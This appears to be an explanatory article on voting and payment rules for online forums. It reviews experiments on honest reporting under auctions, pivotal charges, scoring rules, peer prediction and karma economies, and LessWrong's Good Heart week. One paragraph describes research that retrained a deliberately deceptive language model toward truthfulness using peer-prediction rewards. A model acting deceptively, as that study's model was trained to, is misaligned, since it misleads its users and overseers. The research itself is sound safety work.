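Beccuti and Schneider prove that no payment rule can fully solve this. Suppose most representatives have done so little research that they will accept the proposal whatever they find. One representative has studied it carefully and would honestly reject it if it looked bad. The site can't observe whether the proposal is good, so payments can depend only on effort and on the votes. The others will vote the same way in either case, so the careful representative's expected pay for each vote doesn't depend on what that representative found. No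 payment can therefore make the representative strictly prefer accepting after a good finding and rejecting after a bad one.

A fixed budget also limits how accurate a large committee can be if everyone makes the same effort. Suppose 60 percent of proposals are good, and the budget can pay two representatives to each make enough effort to judge every proposal correctly. If 101 representatives share that budget, Beccuti and Schneider's bound implies that the committee can be right at most 66 percent of the time. With 1,001 representatives, the limit is 62 percent, barely better than the 60 percent it would get by accepting every proposal. The bound does not apply if a few representatives are paid to do most of the work, so a small paid panel could be more accurate than a large committee with the same budget.

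Beccuti and Schneider prove that paying the winning side can also produce more effort and accuracy than sharing the budget regardless of votes. Honest equilibria with these gains exist when the budget is slightly too small for sharing to produce full effort. But if representatives expect one another to accept every proposal, they may all do so, since a lone vote to reject would go unpaid. Beccuti and Schneider therefore don't claim that representatives will settle on the better equilibria.

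## Testing whether people report honestly under these rules

A proof of incentive compatibility shows that voters do best by being honest, but they may not realise it. To test whether people report honestly, experimenters usually assign the valuations themselves. They might tell a student that an item is worth $12 and, if the student wins it, pay them $12 minus the price. An honest bid is then $12, so the experimenters can count how many people bid honestly. A forum can't check its readers this way, because only the reader knows what a post is worth to them. Forum readers also have a harder task than participants in these experiments, because they must work out their valuations before reporting them.

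### Overbidding in second-price auctions

In *Independent Private Value Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1993) ran second-price auctions with business and economics students at the University of Houston. Each student received a value drawn at random between $0 and $28.30 and bid against four or nine others. After every auction, the students saw all the bids next to the bidders' true values. With five bidders, 67 percent of bids were above the bidder's value, 27 percent were within five cents of it, and 6 percent were below. With ten bidders, 58 percent were above.

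The students responded sensibly to the price rule. When the winner paid their own bid, 92 percent of bids in the five-bidder auctions were below value. When the winner paid the third-highest bid, the rule that Vickrey rejected, 90 percent were above value. Both results are in the direction that theory predicts. But the students missed that a second-price auction gives them no reason to bid above their value.

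Students learned little from experience, because overbidding rarely lost them money. A student who bids $15 for an item worth $12 still makes a profit if the next-highest bid is $9. In the five-bidder auctions, winners lost money a quarter of the time, so each student had only a 5 percent chance of a loss in any one auction. The rest of the time, a student could go on believing that a high bid improves the chance of winning at no cost. Only 2 of 21 students bid exactly their value in at least the last five auctions, and Kagel and Levin found no sign that a loss made students bid honestly from then on.

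People do much better when the price rises openly until only one bidder is left. The best strategy is still to stay in until the price reaches one's value, but anyone who stays in longer and wins is certain to lose money. In a 1987 experiment, Kagel, Levin and Ronald Harstad found that after a few rounds, bidders in these auctions learned to stop at their value. A forum that sells one featured slot could copy this by raising the price in steps and asking the remaining bidders whether they still want it, but they would all have to be online at the same time.

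The students in the sealed auctions tended to add a similar amount to their bids whether their values were high or low. This does little damage in an auction, because the order of the bids stays the same if everyone adds the same amount, but in a vote it favours the larger side. Suppose six readers each value pinning a post at 2 points and three others would each lose 5. Pinning it would leave the group 3 points worse off overall. If all nine overstate their feelings by 2 points, the reports add up to 24 in favour and 21 against, and the site pins the post.

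### The pivotal charge in the laboratory

In the first well-controlled tests of the pivotal charge, Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (*Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, 2000) explained the rule to groups of five or ten people, each of whom knew only their own valuation. Fewer than 10 percent of the reports were truthful, according to *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* (Homma, Shen and colleagues, 2018). Attiyeh and colleagues wrote that the failure was much more expensive than they had expected, and they could not explain it. They did "not believe that the pivot mechanism warrants further practical consideration" (quoted in Saijo and Yamato, *セキュア遂行*, "Secure Implementation", 2007).

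In *Can the Pivotal Mechanism Induce Truth-Telling?*, Kawagoe and Mori (2001) found that 16 percent of reports were truthful when participants had only an explanation of the rule, and 47 percent were truthful when participants also had a table of the payoffs from every possible report.

The earlier vote on pinning a post illustrates such a table. Ana values pinning at 5 points, and her gain depends on her own report and the total of everyone else's.

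| Ana's report | Others total −7 | Others total −3 | Others total +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 (honest) | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | −2 | 2 | 5 |

No report beats honesty in any column, which is hard to see from a description of the charge. But in every column at least one lie does just as well, and Kawagoe and Mori argue that this is why people find it hard to recognise honesty as the dominant strategy. In any particular vote, Ana could have ended up with the same amount by reporting something else, so she gets little practice in telling good reports from bad ones.

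### Bad equilibria and costly lies

The same weakness creates equilibria in which people lie and the group makes the wrong decision. Saijo (2004), in *Design Science*, suggests that these equilibria explain the poor laboratory results. The pivotal charge is not *secure*, a term for rules under which honesty is a dominant strategy and every equilibrium leads to the same result as honesty.

Timothy Cason and colleagues compared two of these rules in an experiment that Saijo and Yamato describe in detail. They recruited 80 students in Japan and the United States, assigned half to each rule, and paired them with changing partners. To make the task as easy as possible, they showed the students only payoff tables and didn't explain the rules.

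In a test of the pivotal charge, one student would gain 8 from a project and the other would lose 6, so the right decision was to carry it out. The table had 625 combinations of choices, including 162 equilibria with the right decision and 165 with the wrong one. Pairs of students played 180 times. Both students chose a dominant strategy in 90 of these plays, and they reached a different equilibrium with the right decision in another 60. The project failed in the remaining 30, only one of which was an equilibrium.

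Bad equilibria therefore explain very few of the wrong decisions, since in nearly all of them at least one student could have gained by choosing differently. The result is also better than a comparison with Kawagoe and Mori's 47 percent suggests, because it counts pairs and theirs counts individual reports. If two students' choices are unrelated, each must choose well about 71 percent of the time for both to choose well in half the pairs.

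Under the secure rule, the two students chose a level on a scale, such as the number of days to keep a post pinned. Each reported an ideal level, and the group got the average. Each then paid the square of the gap between that average and the other student's reported ideal. Suppose a student's true ideal is t, the student reports r, and the other reports s. Adding the student's own disappointment to the charge gives a total loss of

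((r + s)/2 − t)² + ((r + s)/2 − s)² = (r − t)²/2 + (s − t)²/2.

The student can't affect the second term. The first term is half the square of the student's misreport, as in a second-price auction with a random price. Lying therefore always lowers the student's payoff, whatever the other student does, apart from the effects of rounding in the payoff table. Both students reported honestly in 146 of 180 cases, or 81 percent.

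This suggests that people are more honest when every lie lowers their payoff than when most lies don't. However, the two groups of students made different kinds of decisions, so the rule may not account for the whole difference. Secure rules are also rare. Saijo notes that only a special type of the Groves mechanism qualifies, and the proof for the rule above requires each person's loss to grow with the square of the distance from their ideal.

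The students also had a reason to dislike the result of honest reporting under the pivotal charge. The project was worth a total of 2 to each pair, but the student who wanted it paid a charge of 6 that nobody received, so a pair that reported honestly ended up 4 worse off than if the project had not gone ahead. Saijo and Yamato think this may have pressured students to depart from their dominant strategies.

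### Comparing the charge with voluntary contributions

A site could avoid the waste by asking users to pledge money and returning it if the pledges fall short. Homma and colleagues compared this rule with the pivotal rule in an experiment where 80 students in Tokyo played 20 rounds in pairs. A project cost 20 and was worth 9 to one student and 13 to the other. Under the pivotal rule, they split the cost equally and paid any charges on top. All the students saw payoff tables instead of the rules.

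The pivotal charge produced the right decision in at least 93 percent of cases, compared with 79 percent for voluntary contributions. Yet the students earned more with voluntary contributions, because most pairs pledged exactly 8 and 12 and wasted nothing. Under the pivotal rule, the student who valued the project at 9 paid 10 for it and lost 1 by taking part.

The 2022 published version of the comparison adds groups who read the rules instead of a payoff table. Voluntary contributions again left students better off, but this time the two rules did not differ significantly in how often they led to the right decision. The payoff table didn't make people more honest here. Under the pivotal charge, 27 of 40 students settled on a dominant strategy after reading the rules, compared with 25 of 40 who saw the table. Kawagoe and Mori's large improvement may therefore depend on the group or the instructions.

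Some students may have misreported out of generosity. The student who valued the project at 9 could lower the other student's charge, at no personal cost, by reporting 10 or more. Three of the 20 students in that role regularly overstated their value. Three of the 20 in the other role usually understated theirs, which could stop the project. Stopping it cost them 1 and saved their partner 1, so both finished with 20. Friends on a forum will probably behave similarly, since in the pinning vote Ben could cut Ana's charge from 3 points to nothing by reporting 7 instead of 4, without raising his own.

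The comparison doesn't justify replacing pivotal charges with pledges on a forum, because each student knew how much the project was worth to the other, which made it easy to find pledges that added up to 20. Homma and colleagues cite an experiment by Marks and Croson in which larger groups using voluntary contributions made the right decision only about half the time. They also cite a 2006 experiment in which Paul Healy compared five ways to choose the level of a public good. Participants were in groups of five and knew only their own preferences, and the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule was the most efficient.

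### Telling bidders that honesty is best

Designers often explain how a rule works without telling participants that they should be honest. Masuda, Sakai and colleagues (2019), in *A strategy-proof mechanism should be announced to be strategy-proof*, tested the effect of telling them. They recruited 252 students at Osaka University for auctions in which three bidders competed for two identical items over 25 rounds. Some auctions used Vickrey's rule for two items, and in others the winners paid their own bids.

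All the students heard the rules and took a quiz on them. Half the groups then received a note saying they could maximise their earnings by "bidding your values as they are, regardless of what others bid". The note also asked them to consider whether this was true and left them free to ignore the advice. The advice was correct for the Vickrey auction but not for the other one. Masuda and colleagues gave it in both auctions to find out how many students would follow advice just because it came from an experimenter.

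| Share of bids exactly equal to value | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey auction, all students | 20.6% | 46.9% |
| Vickrey auction, perfect quiz score | 21.1% | 52.3% |
| Vickrey auction, imperfect quiz score | 19.9% | 36.1% |
| Pay-your-bid auction, all students | 5.8% | 8.3% |

The note raised honest bidding by 26 percentage points in the Vickrey auction and by less than 3 in the other auction, so obedience explains little of the effect. The improvement appeared in the first round, so students didn't need experience to benefit from the advice.

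Without the note, students whose quiz scores showed they understood the rules perfectly were hardly more honest than the others. They could work out who had won and what the winner owed, but knowing this wasn't enough to work out how to bid. The note improved honesty most among students who understood the rules, perhaps because they could check that its advice was right.

Masuda and colleagues treat every bid as a separate observation. Each student made 50 bids, so this makes their estimates look more precise than they are. But even if each student counts as only one observation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the improvement runs from about 9 to 43 percentage points, which still excludes zero.

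More than half the bids were still dishonest after the note, and 45 percent were too high. The items already tended to go to the people who valued them most, so the auction's result improved only from 96.7 to 97.7 percent of the highest possible value. Voters' reports are added together, so the same change in honesty could have a larger effect on the result of a vote.

Advising people to report honestly may work better than explaining the rules in detail. Masuda and colleagues cite an experiment by Pablo Guillen and Rustamdjan Hakimov on a rule for matching people to places, such as pupils to schools. Participants became more honest when told that honesty was best, but less honest when the rule was explained in detail.

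### Showing forecasters how they will be scored

Proper scoring rules raise the same problem. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested one on University of Pittsburgh students with a question they could hardly get wrong. The experimenters chose a red or a blue urn at random, told each student the probability that it was red, and then asked for that probability. If the chance was 8 in 10, the honest answer was 80 percent.

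They used the *binarized scoring rule*, which turns a quadratic score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, here $8. A student who reports a probability q that the urn is red wins with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if it is red and 1 − q² if it is blue. As with the prize lotteries for peer scoring, honesty gives the best overall chance of winning. All the students were told that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning, but some saw more of the numbers behind this statement than others.

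| What students saw | False reports | False reports when the true probability wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No numbers | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Only 15 percent of the students who saw the numbers told the truth in all ten rounds, compared with 50 percent of those who didn't. Those who saw the numbers also tended to move their reports towards 50 percent when the true probability was different.

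A student who knows that the probability of red is 80 percent loses 8 cents on average by reporting 70 percent, because the overall chance of winning falls from 84 to 83 percent. The lower report can still be tempting because it raises the chance of winning from 36 to 51 percent if the urn is blue and cuts it only from 96 to 91 percent if the urn is red. The loss outweighs the gain because red is four times as likely. Some students said afterwards that they had stayed near 50 percent because it guaranteed a 75 percent chance of the prize.

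Danz and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical incentive compatibility from *behavioural incentive compatibility*, which requires people to respond to the incentives as the theory predicts. They propose two minimum tests, and the binarized rule failed both. The first is that showing people the incentives should make them more truthful. The second is that most people who choose directly among the payoffs should pick the one intended for their true belief.

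Hiding the numbers from voters works only until they can infer them. In another version, students started without the numbers but learned their chance of winning after each round. Their false reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two. A forum that shows users their score after every verdict would give them the same kind of feedback. It could publish the formula for anyone to check and still keep the numbers off the voting page. When Danz and colleagues offered the details on request, one student in 60 asked for them.

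The distortion can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated a study that had found that men were more confident than women about their performance in a contest, and that this helped explain why more men chose to compete. They got the same result when they hid the numbers, but the gap in reported confidence disappeared when they showed them.

Healy and Kagel found low rates of misreporting on easy questions, so the 40 percent rate may not hold under every scoring rule. It would be safer for a designer to measure the rate with the instructions and screens the site will use.

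Kawagoe and Mori's payoff table is easier to use than these numbers, which may explain why the table helped and the numbers did harm. In their pivotal table, honesty is at least as good as any other report in every column, so a voter can compare rows without knowing which column will apply. In the scoring table, a false report always improves the result in one column and worsens it in the other, so the voter has to weight the columns by their probabilities to see that honesty is best. The calculator did this weighting and reduced false reports, but they remained more common than in the group that saw no numbers.

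### Tests of scoring against peers

Lehmann found little evidence on whether people are honest under peer scoring. Experiments also have to test two things at once, because a participant's best report depends on whether others are honest.

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports an early controlled experiment with online participants. Players in a repeated game received private information and reported it, and a peer-prediction rule paid them according to how their reports compared. They learned to coordinate on uninformative reports, such as all giving the same answer, even in versions that removed some of the uninformative equilibria or made them less profitable. When payments did not depend on other players' reports, most players told the truth throughout.

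The scoring rule made reports worse in that experiment. The setting favoured coordination, because the same players met repeatedly and lying took no more effort than telling the truth. On a forum, readers may never be matched with the same person twice, and many would not read the post without payment. Still, the result is a reason not to pay people for reports they would give honestly for free.

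Peer scoring looks more useful when people have a strong reason to lie. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) asked small-business owners in India to rank their neighbours' businesses by how much each would gain from a cash grant. The average business earned 9.4 percent a month on extra capital, but those that neighbours ranked in the top third earned between 24 and 30 percent.

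People distorted their rankings when the rankings could affect who got a grant. Simple measures, including payments based on a peer-prediction rule, made the reports more truthful again. This setting resembles a forum more closely than an abstract game does, because forum readers also know one another and want their friends to do well. However, neighbours in a small community know far more about one another's businesses than most readers know about a post's author.

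Another approach, *reciprocal scoring*, scores forecasters on how well they predict the median forecast of other skilled forecasters, so it can be used on questions that nobody can settle. Karger and colleagues (2021) tested it on questions that could be settled later and found that its forecasts were about as accurate as those of people scored against the real outcomes. This is encouraging for long-term questions, but skilled, motivated forecasters may be less likely than ordinary voters to coordinate on an easy answer.

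In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), Qiu, Carroll and Allen also apply peer prediction to language models. They score a model's answers by how well those answers help predict other models' answers, without using a list of correct ones. They took a model that earlier training had made deceptive and retrained it with rewards calculated by a much smaller model. This recovered most of the lost truthfulness, which shows that the scores can distinguish informative answers from deceptive ones. The result is weak evidence of how people would behave, because training adjusts a model towards higher scores whether or not anyone explains the rule to it.

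### What to tell voters

The simplest improvement is to tell voters, next to the question, that honesty is their best strategy. This statement has to be true of the rule in use. Under a pivotal charge, a site can tell voters, "You can't gain by overstating or understating what this is worth to you, whatever other people report." If the site shows the median rating, it can tell them that exaggerating won't move the result closer to the rating they want.

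A site must word its advice more carefully for quadratic voting and peer scoring, because honesty isn't a dominant strategy under either. If voters have a limited budget of credits, the site can advise them to cast votes in proportion to how much they care about each item. Even a simple budget can confuse people, as the misplaced bonus votes in the California study showed. Under peer scoring, the site can say that an honest vote has the best expected score if other readers are honest too. If it promises more than this, readers who discover an exception may stop trusting its advice.

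A worked example should show a lie that leaves the liar worse off. For the pivotal charge, Ana could report 9 for something worth 5 to her and then have to pay 7. Examples in which lying makes no difference are less useful, and listing the gains and losses from each possible forecast may encourage people to hedge.

### Running a pilot

A pilot should start with assigned valuations, so the designer knows what an honest report would be. Suppose a site gives each volunteer a card showing how many points they will gain or lose if the group pins a post. The volunteers vote, the site applies the charges, and everyone keeps the points they have left. The site can then count how many reports match the cards and check whether the group made the right decision.

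Volunteers should be randomly assigned to different instructions. One group could read only the rules, another could also read the advice, and a third could see a payoff table as well. If the site counts one report per person, comparing the first two groups takes about 47 people in each for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the share of honest reports from 20 to 47 percent. Detecting a rise half as large takes about 170 in each. Adding people helps more than collecting extra votes from the same people, because someone who misunderstands the rule in one round will probably misunderstand it in the next.

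The pilot should last at least ten rounds, since a single round would not show how people's behavior changes with experience. Kagel and Levin's bidders failed to improve with experience, and Danz and colleagues' students became less truthful once they learned how the scores worked. Volunteers should also see the same feedback that users will see after launch, since most users will learn from it what penalty a vote carries.

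People can understand the rules and still overbid, as the students Masuda and colleagues tested often did after scoring full marks on the quiz. It would be better to ask volunteers whether they could ever gain by reporting a higher value than the one on their card, and why. The site should also record how many points volunteers have left after charges, because in Homma and colleagues' experiment the rule that led to better decisions left people with less.

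In a second stage, volunteers can vote on real posts with their own valuations. The site no longer knows their true valuations, but it can check some reports by picking a few voters at random and offering each the chance to pin a post for a fixed price of 8 points. The site then carries out their choice. The price doesn't depend on the answer, so the voter has an obvious reason to answer honestly. A voter who has just reported a value of 20 but refuses to pay 8 has probably exaggerated.

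### Signs of misreporting

After launch, the designer has to look for patterns in the votes that suggest dishonesty. These patterns are reasons to investigate but not proof, since each can have an innocent cause.

| Rule | Pattern to look for | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal charge | Many reports at the top of the scale | A few posts matter a great deal to readers |
| Limited budget | Strongest votes from people who leave most of their credits unspent | They read only a few posts |
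| Scored forecasts | Many forecasts of exactly 50 percent | Readers know little about the moderators |
| Peer scoring | Readers agree more with one another but no more with spot checks | Readers' tastes have become more alike |

Forecasts allow the most precise check. If readers give a group of posts a 70 percent chance of approval, moderators should approve about 70 percent of them. If moderators approve 85 percent of those posts, and only 15 percent of the posts that readers gave a 30 percent chance, readers are probably pulling their forecasts towards the middle. Danz and colleagues found a similar pattern when students had to work out a probability for themselves. When the correct answer was not near 50 percent, 11.6 percent of students who saw the payoff numbers still reported exactly 50, four times the share among those who didn't see them.

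Under peer scoring, agreement can rise without readers voting more honestly. If readers' votes almost always match, even when comparing votes on different posts, they are probably upvoting everything. If matches become more common only for votes on the same post, readers may be judging more carefully or all responding to the author's name. The site can test this by hiding the name from a random half of readers and comparing how often votes match within each half.

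## Choosing what the penalty is paid in

Participants in most of these experiments played for money. A forum could more easily deduct karma, because it already keeps a balance for every user. But a second-price rule adds up what different people would give up, and the total means little unless a karma point is worth about the same to all of them.

### Why karma is not a shared unit

Karma is valuable to users only for what it lets them do. On LessWrong, a user's votes get stronger only when their karma reaches certain thresholds. A user well above the last threshold they passed can lose 50 points without any effect on their votes, while a user who has just reached it may lose voting strength with the first point.

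Suppose Dana has 20 karma and Eli has 20,000. Dana wants a post pinned and Eli doesn't. They feel equally strongly, in that each would mind losing the vote as much as losing a tenth of their karma. Dana's honest report is therefore 2 points in favour, and Eli's is 2,000 against. The post stays unpinned, and Eli's penalty is 2 points, or 0.01 percent of Eli's karma. If 500 people like Dana wanted the post pinned, their reports would total 1,000 points, and Eli would still win.

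With the pivotal charge, Dana and Eli both still do best by honestly reporting what the result is worth to them in karma, but a point is worth 1,000 times as much to Dana as to Eli. Dana also can't report more than 20, so even if Dana were willing to give up everything, Eli could win by reporting 21, about 0.1% of Eli's karma.

The site could ask for percentages instead. Dana and Eli would then both report 10 percent, and their votes would cancel out. This works if everyone minds losing a given share of their karma equally, but it lets anyone with a nearly empty account gain influence by risking very little karma, since a user with 1 point could stake 100 percent of it.

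Users also disagree about what karma is worth. In the comments on *Replacing Karma with Good Heart Tokens (Worth $1!)*, which announced a 2022 experiment in paying LessWrong users for karma, one person guessed that a point was worth less than a dollar. Another recalled that the site had offered $500 for good book reviews with at least about 50 karma, or up to $10 a point. *Taking Good Heart Tokens Seriously, So Help Me God*, a post written in response, estimated that the writing behind each point was worth at least a few dollars to the world. But how users respond to a karma penalty depends on what the points are worth to them, not to the world.

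The value of karma also changes as it becomes more plentiful. The same post quotes a list by Nuño Sempere, a researcher, of reasons why upvotes don't track the value of a project, one of which is inflation. As more people joined the Effective Altruism Forum, a post that would once have received 50 upvotes might have received 100 two years later. An author could then have earned back a fixed penalty of 50 points with half as much work. Rule changes can also alter the value of karma, as when LessWrong stopped multiplying the karma from posts by ten.

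### An economy that runs on karma

Karma can still work as a currency in the right setting. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) models people who repeatedly compete in randomly matched pairs for something only one of them can have, such as the next free taxi. Each person secretly bids some of their karma. The higher bidder gets the taxi and pays the bid, either to the other person or into a pool that everyone shares. People who give way therefore have more karma to spend later.

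A bid in this economy doesn't have to equal the bidder's urgency. Karma has no use outside the contests, so its value to a person depends on their balance and on how urgently they expect to need a taxi in future. Someone who is short of karma and has a flight tomorrow does best to bid nothing today, even if they would quite like a taxi. Elokda and colleagues point out that even if people honestly bid what the taxi is worth to them in karma, their bids wouldn't reveal their urgency exactly.

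The allocation can still be efficient, because it only requires that the person with the more urgent trip bid more. Suppose a taxi is worth 1 to people on an ordinary day and 10 on an urgent one. If they bid 1 on ordinary days and 4 on urgent ones, their bids understate the difference, but people with urgent trips still outbid the others.

Elokda and colleagues prove that the economy has an equilibrium. They found numerically that it is usually close to efficient, though they don't prove efficiency. In simulations with 200 people who each took part in 1,000 contests, the results approached those of a planner who could see everyone's urgency, and people took turns more evenly than under the planner.

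This depends on people caring about the future, but less than they care about today. If they care only about today, they bid everything they have. When the winner pays the loser directly, one person at a time then holds all the karma, and contests among everyone else are decided by coin toss. If people value the distant future as much as today, they hoard karma, bidding a single point when their need is urgent and nothing otherwise, and many people with an urgent need have no karma left.

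Like a limited budget of votes, karma mainly shows when something matters most to a person, not who has more at stake overall. In one simulation, most people were in urgent need 10 percent of the time, but a tenth of the population was in urgent need half the time. The planner would have given the needier group the taxi in 68 percent of its contests, but under the karma rule the group won about 44 percent.

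*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) defends this as a form of fairness. It shows that in many settings the equilibrium maximises long-run Nash welfare, which is the product of people's benefits rather than their sum. Doubling the scale on which one person measures their benefits doubles the product for every allocation, so it doesn't change which allocation is best. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide whether Dana's feelings are stronger than Eli's.

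People seem to manage the bidding reasonably well. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk that paired participants at random and varied how urgently each needed the resource. Almost everyone did at least as well as under random allocation. The gains were largest for people whose bids were within about one point of the equilibrium bid on average, but people who missed it by as much as 3 or 4 points still gained.

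### Why a ranking does not fit the model

Every reader sees the same ranking, whereas only one person gets the taxi. Suppose 100 readers would each pay 1 point to move a post to the top, and one reader would pay 50 to keep a rival post there. If the highest single bid wins, the reader who bids 50 beats a group that values the change at 100. If the site instead adds up the bids on each side and charges everyone on the winning side their own bid, each of the 100 can save a point by bidding nothing and letting the others pay.

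A pivotal charge removes that reason to hold back. But nobody pays in this vote, because removing any one of the 100 reports still leaves 99 against 50. The reader who lost therefore receives no extra karma to spend next time. In the taxi economy, people give way because they are paid for it, but in a large vote, a reader who holds back on a minor question saves almost nothing for an important one.

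Forums also don't meet the model's other conditions. The model has a fixed supply of karma, which people can gain only through the contests and the sharing of payments. A forum creates new karma with every upvote, and most of it goes to people who write. The model's competitors are anonymous and drawn at random, while forum readers choose which posts to vote on and often know the authors.

The model fits better when a site gives something to one user at a time. For example, authors could bid karma for an hour of an editor's help. The closest real case that Elokda and colleagues knew of is a system in which American food banks bid "shares" for donated food. Each donation goes to one food bank, and the food banks bid repeatedly.

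### Fees, voting weight, expiring credits and cash

There is no well-known example of a forum that applies a pivotal charge to upvotes. LessWrong's everyday votes are free. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, downvoting an answer carries a flat penalty of one reputation point.

A flat fee is easy to understand and discourages casual downvoting, but it doesn't depend on how much the vote matters. Suppose an answer wastes a little of 30 readers' time, and each would give up half a point to downvote it. If the fee is one point, none of them will. If two people like the answer and upvote it for free, its score is +2. Charging for upvotes as well would treat the two sides equally, but it would still keep everyone with a mild opinion from voting. The fee also fails the test from Nisan's theorem, because a downvoter pays even if the vote changes nothing.

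A site could make users stake their voting weight instead. This suits scored forecasts, because people who predict badly should have less influence on later scores, but it doesn't suit a pivotal charge, which often falls on people who have done nothing wrong. In the pinning vote, Ana lost 3 points for a vote that led to the better result. If she had lost them from a voting weight of 10, her next vote would count for 30 percent less. The site would be reducing people's influence because they had honestly reported caring about something. And a user who plans to leave the forum next week won't mind losing voting weight.

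Credits that expire stop users like Eli from building up a huge balance. If everyone gets 100 credits a month, as in the periodic votes with limited budgets, nobody can outspend a newcomer by a factor of 1,000. However, a reader with 40 credits left on the last evening loses nothing by spending them all on votes.

A gradual tax avoids the deadline. Elokda and colleagues tested one that takes 0.005k² points from a balance of k and shares the proceeds equally. Someone with 20 points loses 2, someone with 100 loses 50, and someone with 200 loses all of them. In their simulations without the tax, patient people slowly built up more points than impatient ones and won more contests. The tax evened this out. They designed it for an average balance of 10, so a forum with balances in the thousands would need a much lower rate.

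Cash has value outside the forum, so people can't treat it as meaningless points. But it gives the rich more influence, and people often object to paying for things they regard as shared. Elokda and colleagues describe New York's charge for driving into Manhattan, which began in January 2025 after decades of argument, with a peak price of $9 instead of the $15 originally proposed. Drivers elsewhere in the United States call toll lanes "Lexus lanes".

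Letting users buy and sell karma would bring back the same problem. *Auctions with Tokens* (2023) models a seller who accepts only tokens that bidders can trade for dollars. Trading gives each token a dollar price, so bidding in tokens leads to the same results as bidding in dollars. A forum with tradable karma would have a shared unit, but Dana could outvote Eli only by having more money.

The most practical currency for pivotal charges is probably a separate credit that users can't trade, with equal allowances and a mild tax on large balances.

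### One balance with several uses

Separate credits also avoid the confusion that arises when karma is a reward, a reputation and a source of voting power at once. Suppose an author earns 500 points for a good guide and then spends 300 on pivotal charges. A newcomer sees 200 on the author's profile and can't tell whether the author writes badly or votes often. The author has also lost voting power. Authors who want to protect their reputation would do best to avoid votes that might incur a charge.

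Upvotes have the same problem. If a reader upvotes a useful post by someone whose judgement they distrust, the post moves up, but its author also gets more say over everyone else's posts. During the 2022 experiment, when upvotes were also worth money, one user objected that a vote now meant "I want this person to have more money" rather than "I want this to be more visible". Another asked for two buttons, one that paid for good comments and one that only expressed agreement.

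Supporters of weighted votes see a user's karma as a record of what the community has valued, and a reason to trust that user more than a new account. LessWrong has used karma-weighted votes to award money. According to *Prizes for the 2021 Review*, the organisers ranked posts mainly by a score that gave users with at least 1,000 karma three times the weight of others.

People earn karma by writing, not by judging well, which weakens this argument. According to Sempere's list, posts by well-known authors, introductory posts and posts on subjects that everyone has an opinion about attract extra upvotes. Users who write such posts gain influence over later votes and can use it to reward more posts of the same kind.

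*Taking Good Heart Tokens Seriously, So Help Me God* suggests using karma in votes on community decisions. It warns that one vote per point would give too much power to a small core of members, so it proposes giving each user as many votes as their strong vote is worth. A user with 1,000 karma would then have 6 votes instead of 1,000. This limits the inequality between users, but voting power still depends on popularity as an author.

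### Voters who stop voting

Some people will respond to a charge by not voting. That is often sensible under a flat fee, but under a pivotal charge it is a mistake for a voter who cares only about the result and the payment, because voters never pay more than the amount they reported. In the pinning vote, Ana would save 3 points by staying out but lose a result worth 5 to her.

The vote can still produce the right decision if people on both sides abstain at the same rate. Suppose 60 readers would each gain 2 points from pinning a post and 40 would each lose 2, for a net gain of 40 points. If half of each side abstains, the reported net gain falls to 20, but the site still pins the post. If half the supporters abstain and all the opponents vote, perhaps because most supporters are new and afraid of emptying their accounts, the reports add up to 60 in favour and 80 against. The site then makes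 the wrong decision, even though everyone who voted was honest.

A site can reduce the fear by giving newcomers enough credits to vote normally and by showing them, before they vote, the largest charge they could face. It should also measure new members' share of a post's readers and of its votes, before and after introducing the charge. If their share of the votes falls while their share of the readers stays the same, the charge is probably keeping them from voting.

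### LessWrong's Good Heart week

On 1 April 2022, LessWrong's organisers announced that they were replacing karma with Good Heart Tokens, worth $1 each. The name is a pun on Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Only votes cast by existing accounts on new posts and comments counted, and users couldn't earn tokens by voting for themselves. The organisers capped earnings at 600 tokens per user and set a minimum payout of 25. A leaderboard at the top of the site showed who had the most tokens.

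Much of the announcement was a joke. It quoted user criticism supposedly simulated by "GPT-10" and predicted that the mathematician Terence Tao would one day receive $10 million within seconds of opening an account. Many readers assumed the money was a joke too. In *Good Heart Donation Lottery*, Worley (2022) asked for upvotes to fund a donation without knowing whether LessWrong had any money to pay out.

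The next day the organisers said that the money was real and that the experiment would run until the end of 7 April. One of them described it as "not a joke (though it is a pun)". They first planned to pay four times as much for votes on posts as for votes on comments, but reduced this to three times that afternoon. They also banned fundraising and voting rings. An editor had added a line to the announcement promising payment at midnight on the first day, but an organiser removed it and said that users would get a lump sum after the week ended. These statements show that the offer was serious, but not how much the organisers eventually paid.

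The money did get people to write. One user published so many old drafts that they reached the limit of five posts a day. Another expected to make about $70, doubted they had created nearly that much value, and said they would spend several hours a week on the site if the payments continued. Worley reached the top five with a series of posts that took an hour or two each, choosing familiar subjects with broad appeal over specialist or controversial ones. *5 Tips for Good Hearting* mocked such strategies by advising people to split good ideas into several posts and write lists. One reader complained afterwards that many of the week's posts were bad.

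Several other people said they felt less willing to comment because they didn't want to look greedy, and one said downvoting a poor comment now felt like taking money from its author. The organisers expected permanent payments to worsen the site's culture by attracting writers and voters with different motives, but thought a week of payments would do little harm.

Voters paid nothing during the week, so it doesn't show how people respond to a charge on votes. A reader with 1,000 karma could give a friend $6 by strongly upvoting a comment, or $18 by strongly upvoting a post at three times the rate. The organisers paid, so the tokens only gave voters a new reason to exaggerate.

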